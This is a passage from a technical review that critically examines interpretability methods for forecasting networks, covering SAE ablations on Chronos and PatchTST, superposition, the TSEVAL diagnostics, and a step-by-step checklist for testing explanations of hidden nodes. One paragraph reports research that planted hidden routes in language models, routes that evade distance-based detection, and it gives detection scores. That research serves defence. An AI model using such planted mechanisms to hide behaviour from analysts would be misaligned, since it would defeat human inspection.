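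Zero may also be a poor baseline for this feature. Most features in such an SAE are zero on most inputs, so zero is usually an ordinary value. But if feature 4616 is active on nearly every window, some of the damage from setting it to zero would come from what Li and Janson call spoofing, not from lost information. Replacing the feature with its average would test this.

A different kind of ablation suggests the opposite about the middle layers. In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) removed whole layers from five forecasters, including Chronos. In all five, removing middle layers harmed the forecasts least, and the first and last layers mattered most. This is not a direct test of Mishra's result, because they tested Chronos on chaotic mathematical systems instead of ETT, and their most detailed analysis of it was of the decoder.

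Both results could be right, because the two methods remove different things. Bao and colleagues removed what a layer adds to the running total in the residual stream, while Mishra removed parts of the total. Suppose the stream has a value of 8 in some direction before block 11, and block 11 adds 0.5. Removing the layer takes away 0.5, but ablating a feature that represents this direction after block 11 can take away all 8.5. The damage Mishra measured therefore shows that the stream carries something important at that depth, but not that the middle layer computed it.

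Mishra concludes more broadly that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes more than on recognising periodic patterns, because ablations in the middle layer do the most damage, and level-shift labels are common there while seasonality labels are rare. But Mishra does not give the label of feature 4616, or compare ablations of level-shift features with ablations of others. Almost three quarters of the features in that layer have no label, so seasonal information could easily pass through them. Bao and colleagues also found attention heads that let Chronos repeat earlier stretches of a series in its forecast, and removing just one of these heads could break the repetition. This is at least some evidence that Chronos uses repeating patterns.

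### Labels and importance across three layers

Mishra describes causal importance as inversely related to semantic richness, which here means the share of features with labels. Only three layers have both a labelled share and ablation results, and they do not show a clear inverse pattern. As the labelled share rises from 4.9 to 25.8 to 59.8 percent, the median effect of removing a feature also rises, from 0.95 to 1.26 to 2.98. The mean and largest effects are highest in the middle layer. The early layer, which has the fewest labels, has the smallest mean effect.

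The median is unreliable too, because it includes the error that the SAE itself adds, which probably differs between layers. The progressive tests exclude that error, but they give only three data points. Removing 64 features did damage of 14.49 in the early layer and 22.71 in the middle layer, but reduced the error in the final layer. The early layer again doesn't fit the pattern, since it has far fewer labels than the middle layer but removing its features did less damage.

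A more direct test would compare labelled and unlabelled features within one layer. Both groups pass through the same SAE, so the error added by its reconstruction would cancel, and the analyst could match the groups for how often their features are active. Mishra does not report which of the ablated features had labels. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a layer with mostly labelled features can lose 64 features without an increase in error. It does not test whether a labelled feature matters less than an unlabelled one.

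Other researchers have already repeated the stronger claim. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) credits Mishra with "revealing causal feature hierarchies" and mentions neither the missing control nor the small number of layers.

### The study of Chronos-2

In *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models*, Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2026) also applied SAEs to a pretrained forecaster, which Yıldırım identifies as Chronos-2. *Chronos-2* (2026) describes this newer model as able to use information from several related series when forecasting each one, whereas Chronos-T5-Large handles one series at a time. *Finding the Zeitgeist* won one of three best paper awards at a workshop on time-series models in April 2026 (TSALM Workshop, *Time Series in the Age of Large Models*, 2026).

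In their abstract, Divo and colleagues make a more modest claim than Mishra does. They report sparse features that "align with coherent temporal patterns" and call the work an initial step. This is a claim about what the features respond to, so a missing reconstruction control would not undermine it. It also does not establish whether forecasts from Chronos-2 depend on those features.

Yıldırım cites the two studies together as having recovered interpretable features from large forecasters. The studies support each other on this point, since they found features that follow recognisable patterns in two different models. But the abstract of the Chronos-2 study contains no evidence for Mishra's contrast between layers. Checking that contrast in Chronos-2 would require ablating features at several depths and comparing each ablation with a run in which the SAE is present and every feature is intact.

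## PatchTST, where the most active features barely move the forecast

*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) introduced PatchTST, a transformer much smaller than Chronos that is usually trained on one dataset at a time. It cuts the recent history of a series into overlapping patches of 16 values, each starting eight steps after the one before. A history of 336 values gives 42 patches, including one extra patch that repeats the last value. The model turns each patch into a list of numbers, attention heads pass information between patches, and a feed-forward layer of hidden nodes processes each patch separately. If the dataset contains several series, PatchTST forecasts each from its own past alone, using the same weights for all of them.

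The last step is linear. If $h_p$ is the list of numbers for patch $p$ after the transformer layers, the forecast for future step $t$ is

$$\hat{y}_t = \mu + s\Big(b_t + \sum_p w_{t,p}\cdot h_p\Big),$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the history. The model removes both before it cuts the patches and restores them at the end. Suppose demand has averaged 30 GW with a standard deviation of 4 GW, and the bracket comes to 0.5. The forecast is 32 GW, but 30 of those 32 never passed through a hidden node. The nodes only affect how far the forecast departs from the recent average.

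### Multiplying the ten most active features by five

Yıldırım trained 32 PatchTST models with a single transformer layer, one for each combination of eight common benchmarks and four horizons, from 96 to 720 steps ahead. The benchmarks were weather, electricity, traffic, exchange rates and four ETT datasets from electricity transformers. On weather and electricity, the models were about as accurate as the published three-layer PatchTST. The largest gap was on ETTh2 at 336 steps, where the single-layer model's mean squared error was 16 percent higher.

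The feed-forward layer has between 32 and 256 hidden nodes, depending on the dataset. Yıldırım trained SAEs of three sizes on the nodes' activations. The largest has four features per node, or 128 for an ETT model and 1,024 for the electricity model. On average, about one to ten of these features are active on a patch.

For each model, Yıldırım summed each feature's activation over the test set, took the ten features with the highest totals and multiplied their activations by five. The forecasts moved by an average of 0.031, and by 0.061 in the most affected model. These figures appear to be in standardised units, because the training data were rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. For a series with a standard deviation of 4 GW, a shift of 0.031 would be about 0.12 GW.

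That shift is small for such a large intervention, but Yıldırım's word "negligible" slightly understates it. It is roughly a tenth of the models' typical forecast error, and about a fifth on electricity. Averaging over the whole horizon can also hide a strong effect on a few steps. A feature that moved each of the next five steps by one standard deviation and left later steps unchanged would score 5/96 = 0.052 at the shortest horizon and 5/720 = 0.007 at the longest.

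### Ranking by activation

Multiplying a feature's activation $z_j$ by five adds $4z_j$ to it. If everything after the hidden nodes were linear, the forecast for step $t$ would change by

$$\Delta\hat{y}_t = 4\,z_j\,r_{t,j},$$

where $r_{t,j}$ combines all the weights between the feature and that forecast. This is four times the effect of ablating the feature to zero, in the opposite direction. Normalisation inside the model may make the formula only approximate, but a ranking by activation leaves out $r_{t,j}$, just as it left out the outgoing weights in the two-node demand forecaster. Activation sizes there were also arbitrary, because anyone could rescale a node. Yıldırım avoids that by fixing the length of the list of weights through which each SAE feature writes to the hidden nodes. A feature's activation then measures how much it adds to the nodes' activations, but what those nodes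 add to the forecast still depends on the weights that follow.

The experiment shows that a feature can be among the most active in the model without having much influence on the forecast. Yıldırım did not amplify any less active features, so the experiment cannot show whether the top ten were weaker or stronger than the rest, or that no feature matters. With at most 1,024 features in a model, it would be feasible to test every one and rank them by effect.

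It is also unclear whether the ten features were amplified together or one at a time. If they were amplified together, features that push the forecast in opposite directions could have cancelled out. If they were amplified one at a time, an average over the ten could hide one strong feature among nine weak ones.

Language models give a clearer comparison, because researchers have measured activity and influence for the same features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) sampled 100 SAE features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models and found the 20 tokens that each feature's output weights favour most. A feature got a high input score if it was most active on those tokens, and a high output score if amplifying it made the model more likely to produce them. Few features scored high on both.

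One feature that was active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Amplifying it strongly only made the model repeat "school". Another feature had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it by a suitable amount produced fluent sentences about hair. When Arad and colleagues discarded features with low output scores, the remaining ones were about twice as effective at steering the text. Part of that gain is expected, because the output score and the measure of success count the same tokens. But steering also improved on a separate benchmark, from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer.

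### Switching off the whole feed-forward layer

A small effect from ten features is not informative if the layer that contains them barely affects the forecasts. In an appendix, Yıldırım sets all the hidden nodes in the layer to zero and measures how much the forecasts worsen. The table compares this to the effect of replacing the nodes' activations with the largest SAE's reconstruction, and to how much the forecasts shift when the top ten features are amplified.

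| Dataset and horizon | Rise in squared error, all nodes at zero | Rise in squared error, SAE reconstruction | Shift from amplifying the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 steps | 131.4% | 2.9% | 0.045 |
| Weather, 96 steps | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0.029 |
| Traffic, 96 steps | 40.3% | 0.3% | 0.052 |
| ETTh1, 96 steps | 7.0% | 0.0% | 0.022 |
| Exchange rates, 192 steps | −6.6% | 0.6% | 0.038 |

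Zeroing the layer raised the error in 29 of the 32 models, with a median rise of 5.8 percent. (The appendix's text gives 28 and 6.8 percent, which do not match its table.) On the ETT datasets the layer contributed little, so none of its features could have much influence. But on Electricity at 96 steps, zeroing it raised the root mean square error from 0.361 to 0.549, so the forecasts must have moved by at least the difference, 0.188, in root mean square terms. That is about four times the shift from amplifying the top ten features, although the two averages are not quite comparable.

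However, setting the nodes to zero can overstate how much their variation matters, because it also removes their average output, which an SAE can store in a constant instead of a feature. On traffic at 336 steps, the smallest SAE had an average of 0.3 active features per patch, so at least 70 percent of patches had none. Assuming this SAE has the usual constant term, it gave the network the same values for all of those patches. The error still rose by only 3.0 percent, compared with 12.3 percent when the nodes were set to zero. Much of the layer's apparent influence may therefore come from a constant, which amplifying features would not change. Setting the nodes to their averages would separate the constant's effect from that of the variation, but Yıldırım reports only the zero baseline.

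Some of the reported shift may come from the SAE itself. Yıldırım compares the amplified forecasts with the "original" ones, which could mean forecasts made without the SAE. On electricity at 96 steps, inserting the SAE without amplifying anything raised the mean squared error by 0.0038. If the shifts it caused were unrelated to the forecast errors, their typical size was $\sqrt{0.0038}$, or about 0.06. The reported shift was smaller, at 0.045, so amplifying the top ten features could have moved the forecasts by even less than that.

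### Superposition and the size of the dictionary

Yıldırım mainly asked whether these forecasters use superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions (values in its activation vector). Here a feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activations, whether or not an SAE has found it.

A single number $h$ can store two features. Let $a$ be 1 on stormy days and $b$ be 1 on public holidays, and set $h = a - b$. Later nodes can recover the storm as $\max(0, h)$ and the holiday as $\max(0, -h)$:

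| Storm $a$ | Holiday $b$ | $h$ | Recovered storm | Recovered holiday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row fails. If storms and holidays occur independently, each on one day in 100, they coincide on one day in 10,000, and the saving may be worth the occasional error. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call such errors interference in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the networks stored four, in two opposed pairs like the one above, and at 90 percent they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

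The overlap is unavoidable only when the features outnumber the dimensions. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) explains that a network with at least as many dimensions as features can give each feature a direction at right angles to the others.

When Yıldırım replaced the activations with SAE reconstructions, the smallest SAEs, with half as many features as nodes, preserved the forecasts almost as well as the largest. The average difference in test error was 0.214 percent. Yıldırım reasons that if a layer stores many features in superposition, a larger SAE should preserve the forecasts better, because it can recover features that a small one must merge or drop. The larger SAE helped most on traffic at 336 steps, where it cut the rise in error from 3.0 to 1.2 percent.

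The Electricity results best support the conclusion that forecasting on these benchmarks does not need superposition. At 96 steps, replacing the layer's 256 nodes with 128 features raised the error by 3.3 percent, while removing the layer more than doubled it. The ETT results are weaker evidence because removing the layer did little damage there.

The test is weaker evidence about whether superposition is present, because it cannot detect features that the layer stores but the forecast does not use. Yıldırım acknowledges that superposition could exist in these models. The sparsity penalty could also have kept the SAEs from finding more features. On electricity, the largest SAE averaged 2.4 active features per patch at the chosen penalty and 176 at a penalty one hundredth as strong. Yıldırım reports these counts for four penalties, but the forecast comparison for only one.

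The paper's abstract also says that large parts of the larger SAEs stayed inactive. This was true on traffic at the three longer horizons, where 55 to 66 percent of the features were never active. In all the other models, at most 7 percent of the features were never active.

Finally, finding no superposition in the feed-forward layer doesn't rule it out in the residual stream, which is half as wide. Yıldırım argues that the result is informative because pressure to compress features should be weakest in the wider layer, but that also makes superposition least likely there in the first place.

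### Six diagnostics for one feature

*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, October 2026) offers a more systematic way to test features in forecasters. It introduces an SAE designed for time series, also called TSAE, and a protocol called TSEVAL for checking what the SAE's features can explain.

TSAE has one set of features that all the variables in a dataset share, and a private set for each variable. For a hidden activation $h$ belonging to variable $c$, the reconstruction is

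$$\hat{h} = D^{\text{sh}}z^{\text{sh}} + D_c^{\text{priv}}z^{\text{priv}} + b.$$

The SAE calculates whether a feature is active separately from how strongly it is active, so training it to keep few features active does not directly shrink their values. Training also penalises changing which features are active between neighbouring patches that look alike. A final round of training keeps forecasts made from the SAE's reconstructions close to the forecaster's original forecasts.

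TSEVAL keeps the claims people make about a feature apart:

| Diagnostic | What it checks |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether the SAE reconstructs the hidden activations accurately |
| Coherence | Whether a feature is active in consistent contexts, such as one variable or one kind of period |
| Calibration | Whether its activation follows a measurable property of the raw series |
| Forecast sensitivity | How much the forecast error changes when the feature is removed |
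| Hidden control | Whether removing the same direction without using the SAE's reconstruction has the same effect |
| Input baselines | Whether the feature adds information to standard measures of which inputs matter |

Coherence and calibration support response claims. Only forecast sensitivity and its control test whether the forecast depends on the feature.

### The sensitivity formula and its control

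Let $\hat{h}$ be the SAE's reconstruction with every feature intact and $\hat{h}^{(-i)}$ the reconstruction with feature $i$ set to zero. The rest of the forecaster, $f$, turns either one into a forecast, and $\ell$ measures the forecast's error against the outcome $y$. Liu and Xie define forecast sensitivity as

$$\mathrm{FIS}_i = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(\hat{h}^{(-i)}), y) - \ell(f(\hat{h}), y)\big].$$

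Both terms contain the SAE, so both include its reconstruction error, whereas Mishra compared ablated runs of Chronos with the original model.

Like CRPS in the Chronos study, the formula measures error and can miss a change in the forecast. If $e$ is the forecast error before the ablation and $\delta$ is the change in the forecast, then with squared error

$$\mathrm{FIS}_i = \mathbb{E}[2e\delta + \delta^2].$$

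The first term can be negative and cancel the second. Reporting the average size of $\delta$ as well would reveal the change.

The control subtracts the feature's direction from the original hidden activation, without putting the reconstruction into the network. If $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ writes, the two interventions are

$$\hat{h} \to \hat{h} - z_i d_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad h \to h - z_i d_i.$$

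Both interventions remove the same contribution, the first from the SAE's reconstruction and the second from the original activations. If the forecast changes only in the first case, the effect depends on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction and may not occur in the intact forecaster. Comparing the two is useful when several nonlinear layers follow. If all the remaining steps are linear, both interventions change the forecast by exactly the same amount, regardless of the SAE's quality. PatchTST's final step is linear, so the comparison reveals little if the activations come from just before it.

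Liu and Xie do not tabulate sensitivity scores or results from the control. Their evidence that features affect forecasts comes from a case study in the appendix, which measures how much the forecast shifts instead of how much its error changes. They chose features whose activation followed a physical property of the series and paired each with a control feature that followed the property less closely but was active about as often, within a factor of 1.4. They then set each feature to zero in the SAE's reconstruction and compared the shifts, using 12 strongly activating samples per feature.

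| Dataset | Shared feature: shift relative to its control | Private feature: shift relative to its control |
|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 2.04 | 2.97 |
| ETTh2 | 2.05 | 1.06 |
| ETTm1 | 2.40 | 1.30 |

On all three datasets, the shared features moved the forecast about twice as much as their controls. The private feature on ETTh2 barely differed from its control in effect. These results cover only a few selected features from one training run, and the ratios do not show whether the shifts were large enough to matter to a forecaster. Features and controls were matched on how often they were active, not how strongly. Removing a stronger feature subtracts more from the hidden activation, which alone could produce a ratio above 1.

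### Fidelity and physical correlation

In the main comparison, Liu and Xie trained TSAE and four standard kinds of SAE on PatchTST activations from four datasets. The ETTh2 results show most clearly that an SAE can do well on one diagnostic and poorly on another. Forecast error here means how far the forecasts moved, relative to their variance, when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. Both error columns are in thousandths.

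| SAE | Reconstruction error | Forecast error | Physical correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSAE | 6.04 | 2.70 | 0.571 |
| L1 | 7.99 | 3.66 | 0.600 |
| Gated | 8.19 | 3.76 | 0.604 |
| TopK | 9.88 | 4.56 | 0.498 |
| JumpReLU | 10.86 | 4.79 | 0.752 |

The JumpReLU SAE's features tracked physical properties most closely, but its reconstructions were the least accurate and changed the forecasts most. An analyst who chose an SAE for how clearly its features could be labeled would therefore pick the one that preserved the forecaster's computation least well.

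This pattern does not hold on every dataset. On ETTh2, TopK had a lower physical correlation than TSAE and also reconstructed less accurately. On the weather dataset, all five correlations were between 0.310 and 0.321, too close to rank. The correlations are somewhat inflated, because the protocol compares each feature with eight physical properties and keeps the best match.

TSAE had the lowest forecast error on all four datasets, but only TSAE had a final round of training that targets the forecasts directly. On DLinear, a simple linear forecaster, the Gated SAE did better than TSAE on both kinds of error.

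### Tracking slope without affecting the forecast

Liu and Xie warn that a feature can follow slope or volatility even when the forecast is insensitive to the direction it writes. PatchTST's final step shows how. If a feature with activation $z_i$ writes direction $d_i$ into patch $p$ just before that step, its contribution to the forecast for step $t$, before rescaling, is

$$z_i\,(w_{t,p}\cdot d_i).$$

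Suppose the hidden activation has two values, the forecast weights are $(4, -3)$, and each unit of a feature's activation adds $(0.6, 0.8)$ to the hidden activation. The dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the feature would not change the forecast even if its activation rose in exact proportion to the slope of the series. A second feature that adds $(0.8, 0.6)$ would raise the forecast by 1.4 per unit of activation, even if nobody could find a label for it.

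A forecaster's activations can contain a patch's slope even if the forecast does not use it. The slope is a weighted sum of the patch's 16 values. In Yıldırım's smallest models, each patch becomes a list of 16 numbers, which is enough to preserve all 16 values, so the slope is available before any hidden node processes the patch. The residual stream carries it forward, and training the forecaster does not necessarily remove it. An ordinary SAE is trained only to reconstruct the activations, so it may devote a feature to the slope because the slope varies a lot.

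Overlapping patches can also make the effect disappear. Most values fall in two neighbouring patches, and the final step has separate weights for each patch, so a slope feature's effects through the two patches can cancel, like the opposing paths in the image classifiers.

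## How to check an explanation of a hidden node

The tests in the earlier cases work best in sequence, because most of them can miss an error that a later one can catch. For example, the two-node demand forecaster predicted a fall of 1.5 GW on a hot public holiday, and the explanation to check is that the holiday node, B, was responsible.

### 1. State the claim so that it can fail

A testable claim about a hidden node specifies the forecast, the feature of the output, the baseline value and the result that would refute it. An example is "On this holiday, replacing node B's activation with its value on a working day changes the forecast from a fall to a rise", which is false if the network still forecasts a fall. "Node B matters on holidays" is much harder to refute, because it is compatible with almost any result, including B raising the forecast or lowering it.

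Writing the claim down before testing it stops an analyst from picking the baseline that gives the answer they hoped for, though it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

### 2. Add up the contributions

The constant plus every node's contribution should equal the forecast. On the holiday, 0.5 + 1.0 − 3.0 = −1.5, which matches the forecast, so nothing is missing. In a deeper network, a layer's conductances should add up to the forecast minus the forecast for the baseline input. If the analysis uses an SAE, the sum needs a separate term for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

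A gap may come from a route that bypasses the layer, or from an average that the model adds back at the end, as PatchTST does. A 2 GW gap could matter more than a node that contributes 1 GW, so its source is worth finding before going on. But a correct total does not show that the split is right, because adding 10 GW to A's figure and taking 10 GW from B's would leave the total unchanged.

### 3. Compare gross with net, and score disagreements separately

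An explanation can be checked by computing the nodes' gross and net contributions to each forecast and noting whether the nodes push it in opposite directions. A large gap between gross and net is a sign that a node can be strongly active and still be outweighed by the others.

Over many forecasts, it is tempting to count how often a node's contribution has the same sign as the forecast. Take an invented log of 200 forecasts from a network with two hidden nodes, A and B:

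| | Forecasts | Forecast has A's sign | Forecast has B's sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 140 | 140 | 140 |
| A and B disagree | 60 | 9 | 51 |
| All | 200 | 149 (74.5%) | 191 (95.5%) |

A matches the forecast's direction 74.5 percent of the time, which makes it look like a fair guide to what the network will do. But when A and B disagree, the forecast follows A in only 9 cases out of 60, or 15 percent. The 140 agreements cannot show which node decides the direction, because both nodes get credit for every one of them. If $a$ is the share of forecasts on which the nodes agree and $d$ is the share of disagreements that a node wins, its overall score is

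$$a + (1-a)\,d = 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.15 = 0.745.$$

The overall score mostly measures how often the nodes agree. A node that lost every disagreement would still score 70 percent. If the log came from a mild season in which the nodes agreed 95 percent of the time, A would score almost 96 percent while losing 85 percent of the disagreements.

Scoring the disagreements separately has limits too. The forecast followed B in 51 of the 60 disagreements, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 74 to 92 percent, but only if the cases are independent. If they come from a dozen long weekends, the evidence is much weaker. "The forecast follows B" also does not explain the nine forecasts that followed A. In a deeper network, B could match the forecast because both respond to something else, so the next step is to intervene.

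### 4. Find the driving node under more than one baseline

To check an explanation, an analyst can ablate each node in turn and record how far the forecast moves and whether its direction reverses, then repeat the test with a second baseline, such as the node's average on similar days. This helps an analyst avoid choosing a node just because it is the most active, and shows whether the conclusion depends on the baseline. In the demand forecaster, ablating B reversed the forecast when the baseline was zero but not when it was the Saturday average.

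If the network in the log has no constant and adds its two nodes, ablating B to zero reverses all 51 forecasts that followed B, because only A's contribution is left, and it points the other way. Fewer may reverse if B is set to its average instead, and the analyst should report both counts. In the 140 cases where the nodes agree, ablating either one to zero leaves the forecast's direction unchanged, so the driving node is the one whose removal changes the forecast more.

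### 5. Ablate nodes in pairs

A node can look unimportant because another node can do the same job. To expose such a backup, ablate two nodes together and compare the change in the forecast, $\Delta_{CD}$, with the sum of the changes from ablating each one alone:

$$I_{CD} = \Delta_{CD} - \Delta_C - \Delta_D$$

In the network that outputs the larger of C (3.0 GW) and D (2.8 GW), this gives −3.0 + 0.2 − 0 = −2.8 GW, the amount the single ablations missed.

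An $I$ of zero doesn't rule out a shared role. If there are two identical copies of node B, their effects add up, so $I$ is zero, but the forecast changes from a fall to a rise only when both copies are ablated. The forecast's direction is therefore also worth recording for each pair.

A layer of 128 nodes has 8,128 pairs, few enough to test, but the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3 have about 148 million. A faster search is to ablate the suspected driving node, see which other nodes' contributions change, and then ablate those nodes together with it. This can still miss larger groups. For example, if a third node were at 2.7 GW, ablating C and D together would lower the forecast by only 0.3 GW.

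### 6. Set the node to chosen values

Ablation compares only two values of a node, so an explanation can be right about both and still be wrong about the values between them. Suppose an analyst says that B works as a switch, so that any activity, however small, lowers the forecast by 3 GW. The table shows a test of this claim on the hot holiday, with B set to four values.

| B set to | Share of workplaces closed that gives this value | Forecast if B is a switch (GW) | Actual forecast (GW) |
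|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% or less | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| 1.0 | 75% | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 100% | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The switch explanation passes the ablation test in the first and last rows and fails in the other two. The correct explanation is that B subtracts 2 GW from the forecast for each unit of activation.

The chosen values should be ones the node actually takes. Multiplying B's activation by five would give a forecast of −13.5 GW, which the network could never produce from real inputs on a 30-degree day. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) mentions experiments that multiply feature values by up to 15. Even with realistic values, the forecast can match the prediction for the wrong reason.

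### 7. Test the label on new data

The check uses days that played no part in choosing the label, preferably whole weeks from another season, because neighbouring hours are too alike to be a fresh test. It measures how often the node is active when the label applies, and how often the label applies when the node is active.

B's label fails this test. B is active on every public holiday, but it is also active on ordinary weekends, when about 70 percent of workplaces close. In a year with 104 weekend days and ten public holidays, all on weekdays, "holiday" covers only ten of the 114 days on which B is active, or about 9 percent. "Workplaces closed" is a better label, and it would also cover a snowstorm that shut half the city's offices. The earlier tests could not catch this error because they measured B's effect on the forecast, not what activates B.

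### 8. Repeat with random nodes and retrained networks

Running the same tests on randomly chosen nodes that are active about as often as the explained node provides a baseline. If ablating a typical random node reverses nearly as many forecasts, the explained node is not unusually important to the forecasts. An untrained copy of the network is a useful control for the label, since readable labels also turned up in random language models.

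The next step is to retrain the network from several random starting points and look for a node with a similar response and a similar contribution, since node numbers don't carry over from one training run to another. If no retrained network has such a node, the explanation may still be true of the original network, but it doesn't extend to other networks trained on the same data. An explanation that holds only for the original network is enough for an operator who wants to know why the system in use forecast a fall, but not for a hydrologist who wants to claim that networks learn baseflow.

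### States the network never meets

In *Linear Lens*, Danish, Aziz and colleagues (2026) object to every step that changes a node. They argue that perturbing a model or altering its activations changes its original logic, so the analyst explains a different model from the one that made the decision.

Grant and colleagues show that such interventions often take a network outside its normal states. Suppose the activations of two nodes always fall within a circle of radius $r$. One input puts them at $(r, 0)$ and another at $(0, r)$, measured from the centre. Copying the first node's value from the first input into the second gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the circle, $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre. They prove that copying values can also produce points outside almost any other shape. The exception is a box whose sides line up with the nodes, where every value of one node can occur with every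 value of the other.

The demand forecaster is an exception because node A depends only on temperature and node B only on closures. Setting B to zero on the hot holiday puts the nodes in exactly the state they would have on an equally hot working day. The objection does apply to the XOR network, where removing the AND node on the input (1, 1) leaves activations of 1, 1 and 0, which no real input produces.

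An unusual state is harmless if what is unusual about it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. Grant and colleagues give a small example of a harmful one. The output is the sum of three ReLU nodes, and a positive total means class A. The researchers added the average difference between the states of class A and class B to each class B state.

| State | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
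| Class A, first case | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second case | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, both cases | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first case, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second case, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The change turns both class B cases into class A, as the analyst would have predicted. But in the first case it works only through node 3, which is inactive in every natural state, so the network never uses this route naturally.

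To test whether analysts could detect this in language models, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted such routes in four models. The routes were inactive on every test prompt but could change the answer when an intervention pushed the activations out of their usual range. Switching the routes off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

One safeguard is to measure how far the altered activations are from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how language models state their confidence, reports that activations after its interventions had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals, well within natural variation. In Liu and Chen's tests, however, two common distance measures were poor at picking out successes that used a planted route. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the measures scored between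 0.21 and 0.46 on a task about pronouns and at most 0.62 on the other task. A more convincing check in the confidence study was to intervene at the next position in the text, which disturbed the activations about as much but had a markedly different effect on the stated confidence.

Liu and Chen did better by repeating each intervention while holding every later neuron within the range it takes on natural inputs that lead to the same answer. If the effect disappeared, it had depended on abnormal activity. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the planted route pushed single neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. The test should also work on forecasting networks, with the later nodes held to the range they take on days when the forecast has the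 same direction.

In GPT-2 and Pythia models with nothing planted, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did for one task, but those interventions had to avoid the directions in which activations normally vary most. The problem therefore seems uncommon in ordinary tests, though the method cannot reliably detect abnormal combinations of activations.

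The danger is greater when the analyst searches for an intervention that works. Liu and Chen trained interventions to produce the desired answer in models with planted routes. On the pronoun task, when the planted routes were the easily detected kind, most of the effect came through those routes in 81 to 100 percent of the successes. This is another reason to decide on the claim and the intervention in advance.

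### Linear Lens and what observation can show

Danish and colleagues designed Linear Lens to explain a forecaster without changing anything in it. They applied it to networks that forecast the next 24 hours of energy use for ten buildings or groups of residences. For neuron $i$ and input $j$, it averages the size of input times weight over $m$ samples, then divides by the total for all the inputs:

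$$\mu_{j,i} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\lvert x_{k,j}W_{i,j}\rvert, \qquad \pi_{i,j} = \frac{\mu_{j,i}}{\sum_{j'}\mu_{j',i}}$$

The shares $\pi_{i,j}$ show which inputs have the most influence on the neuron. Linear Lens then computes their entropy, which is low when one input dominates and high when the influence is evenly spread. A neuron counts as "monosemantic", meaning that it responds to one input, if its entropy is more than 1.645 standard deviations below its layer's average. It counts as "dead" if its entropy is above the average by more than the same amount, and as "polysemantic" otherwise.

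The shares are useful evidence for a response claim, but the three categories are much less informative. Danish and colleagues report that over 90 percent of first-layer neurons are typically polysemantic. If the entropies are normally distributed, these cut-offs put 90 percent of neurons in that category whatever the network has learned. "Dead" is also misleading, since a neuron with large, equal weights on every input would qualify. Danish and colleagues acknowledge that such neurons can still affect the forecast.

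They also tested the method on four neurons whose roles they had designed. The measured shares of influence matched the design, with 95 percent of the first neuron's influence coming from the intended input. The entropies were −0.88, −0.78, 0.05 and 1.62 standard deviations from the average. All four lie between the cut-offs, so the method's own rule classifies every neuron as polysemantic. The paper nevertheless reports two as monosemantic and one as dead, as designed.

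For deeper layers, Linear Lens applies the same formula to the previous layer's activations. On the hot holiday, this would give A 25 percent of the influence on the forecast and B 75 percent. It would correctly rank B first, but it would not show that the nodes push in opposite directions, because the formula uses absolute values. Averaging over many days can also reverse the ranking. If a heat node adds 1 GW on 100 days and a holiday node subtracts 3 GW on 10 days, the heat node gets 77 percent of the influence, although the holiday node outweighs it whenever both are active.

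Danish and colleagues had 400 people rate the explanations for clarity, trust and usefulness. They report that comprehensibility improved steadily over three stages of explanation. The median rating rose from 3.91 to 4.40, but the mean in the same table fell from 4.88 to 3.37, so at least one set of figures must be wrong. In any case, readers' ratings cannot show whether an explanation accurately describes the network.

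Even a better formula could not show from past activations and forecasts alone how much a forecast depends on C, because dependence concerns what would happen without C. Suppose one network outputs C's value and another outputs the larger of C and D. If C has been larger every day so far, the two networks have produced identical activations and forecasts. Yet when C is 3.0 and D is 2.8, ablating C lowers the first network's forecast to 0 and the second's only to 2.8.

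An analyst could find the difference by reading how each network combines its nodes and calculating the output without C, but that calculation is itself an intervention, done on paper. It is enough for a network with one hidden layer and a linear output, where a node's contribution equals the effect of setting it to zero, so the two sides have little to disagree about in that case. In a deeper network, removing a node also changes what the later layers compute, and the practical way to find out how is to run them.

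Using real inputs is a partial compromise. Comparing the hot holiday with an equally hot working day keeps the network in natural states, and in the demand forecaster it isolates B. In a larger network, many other nodes would differ too, so the comparison would show the effect of the holiday but not of any one node.

### Building the explanation into the forecaster

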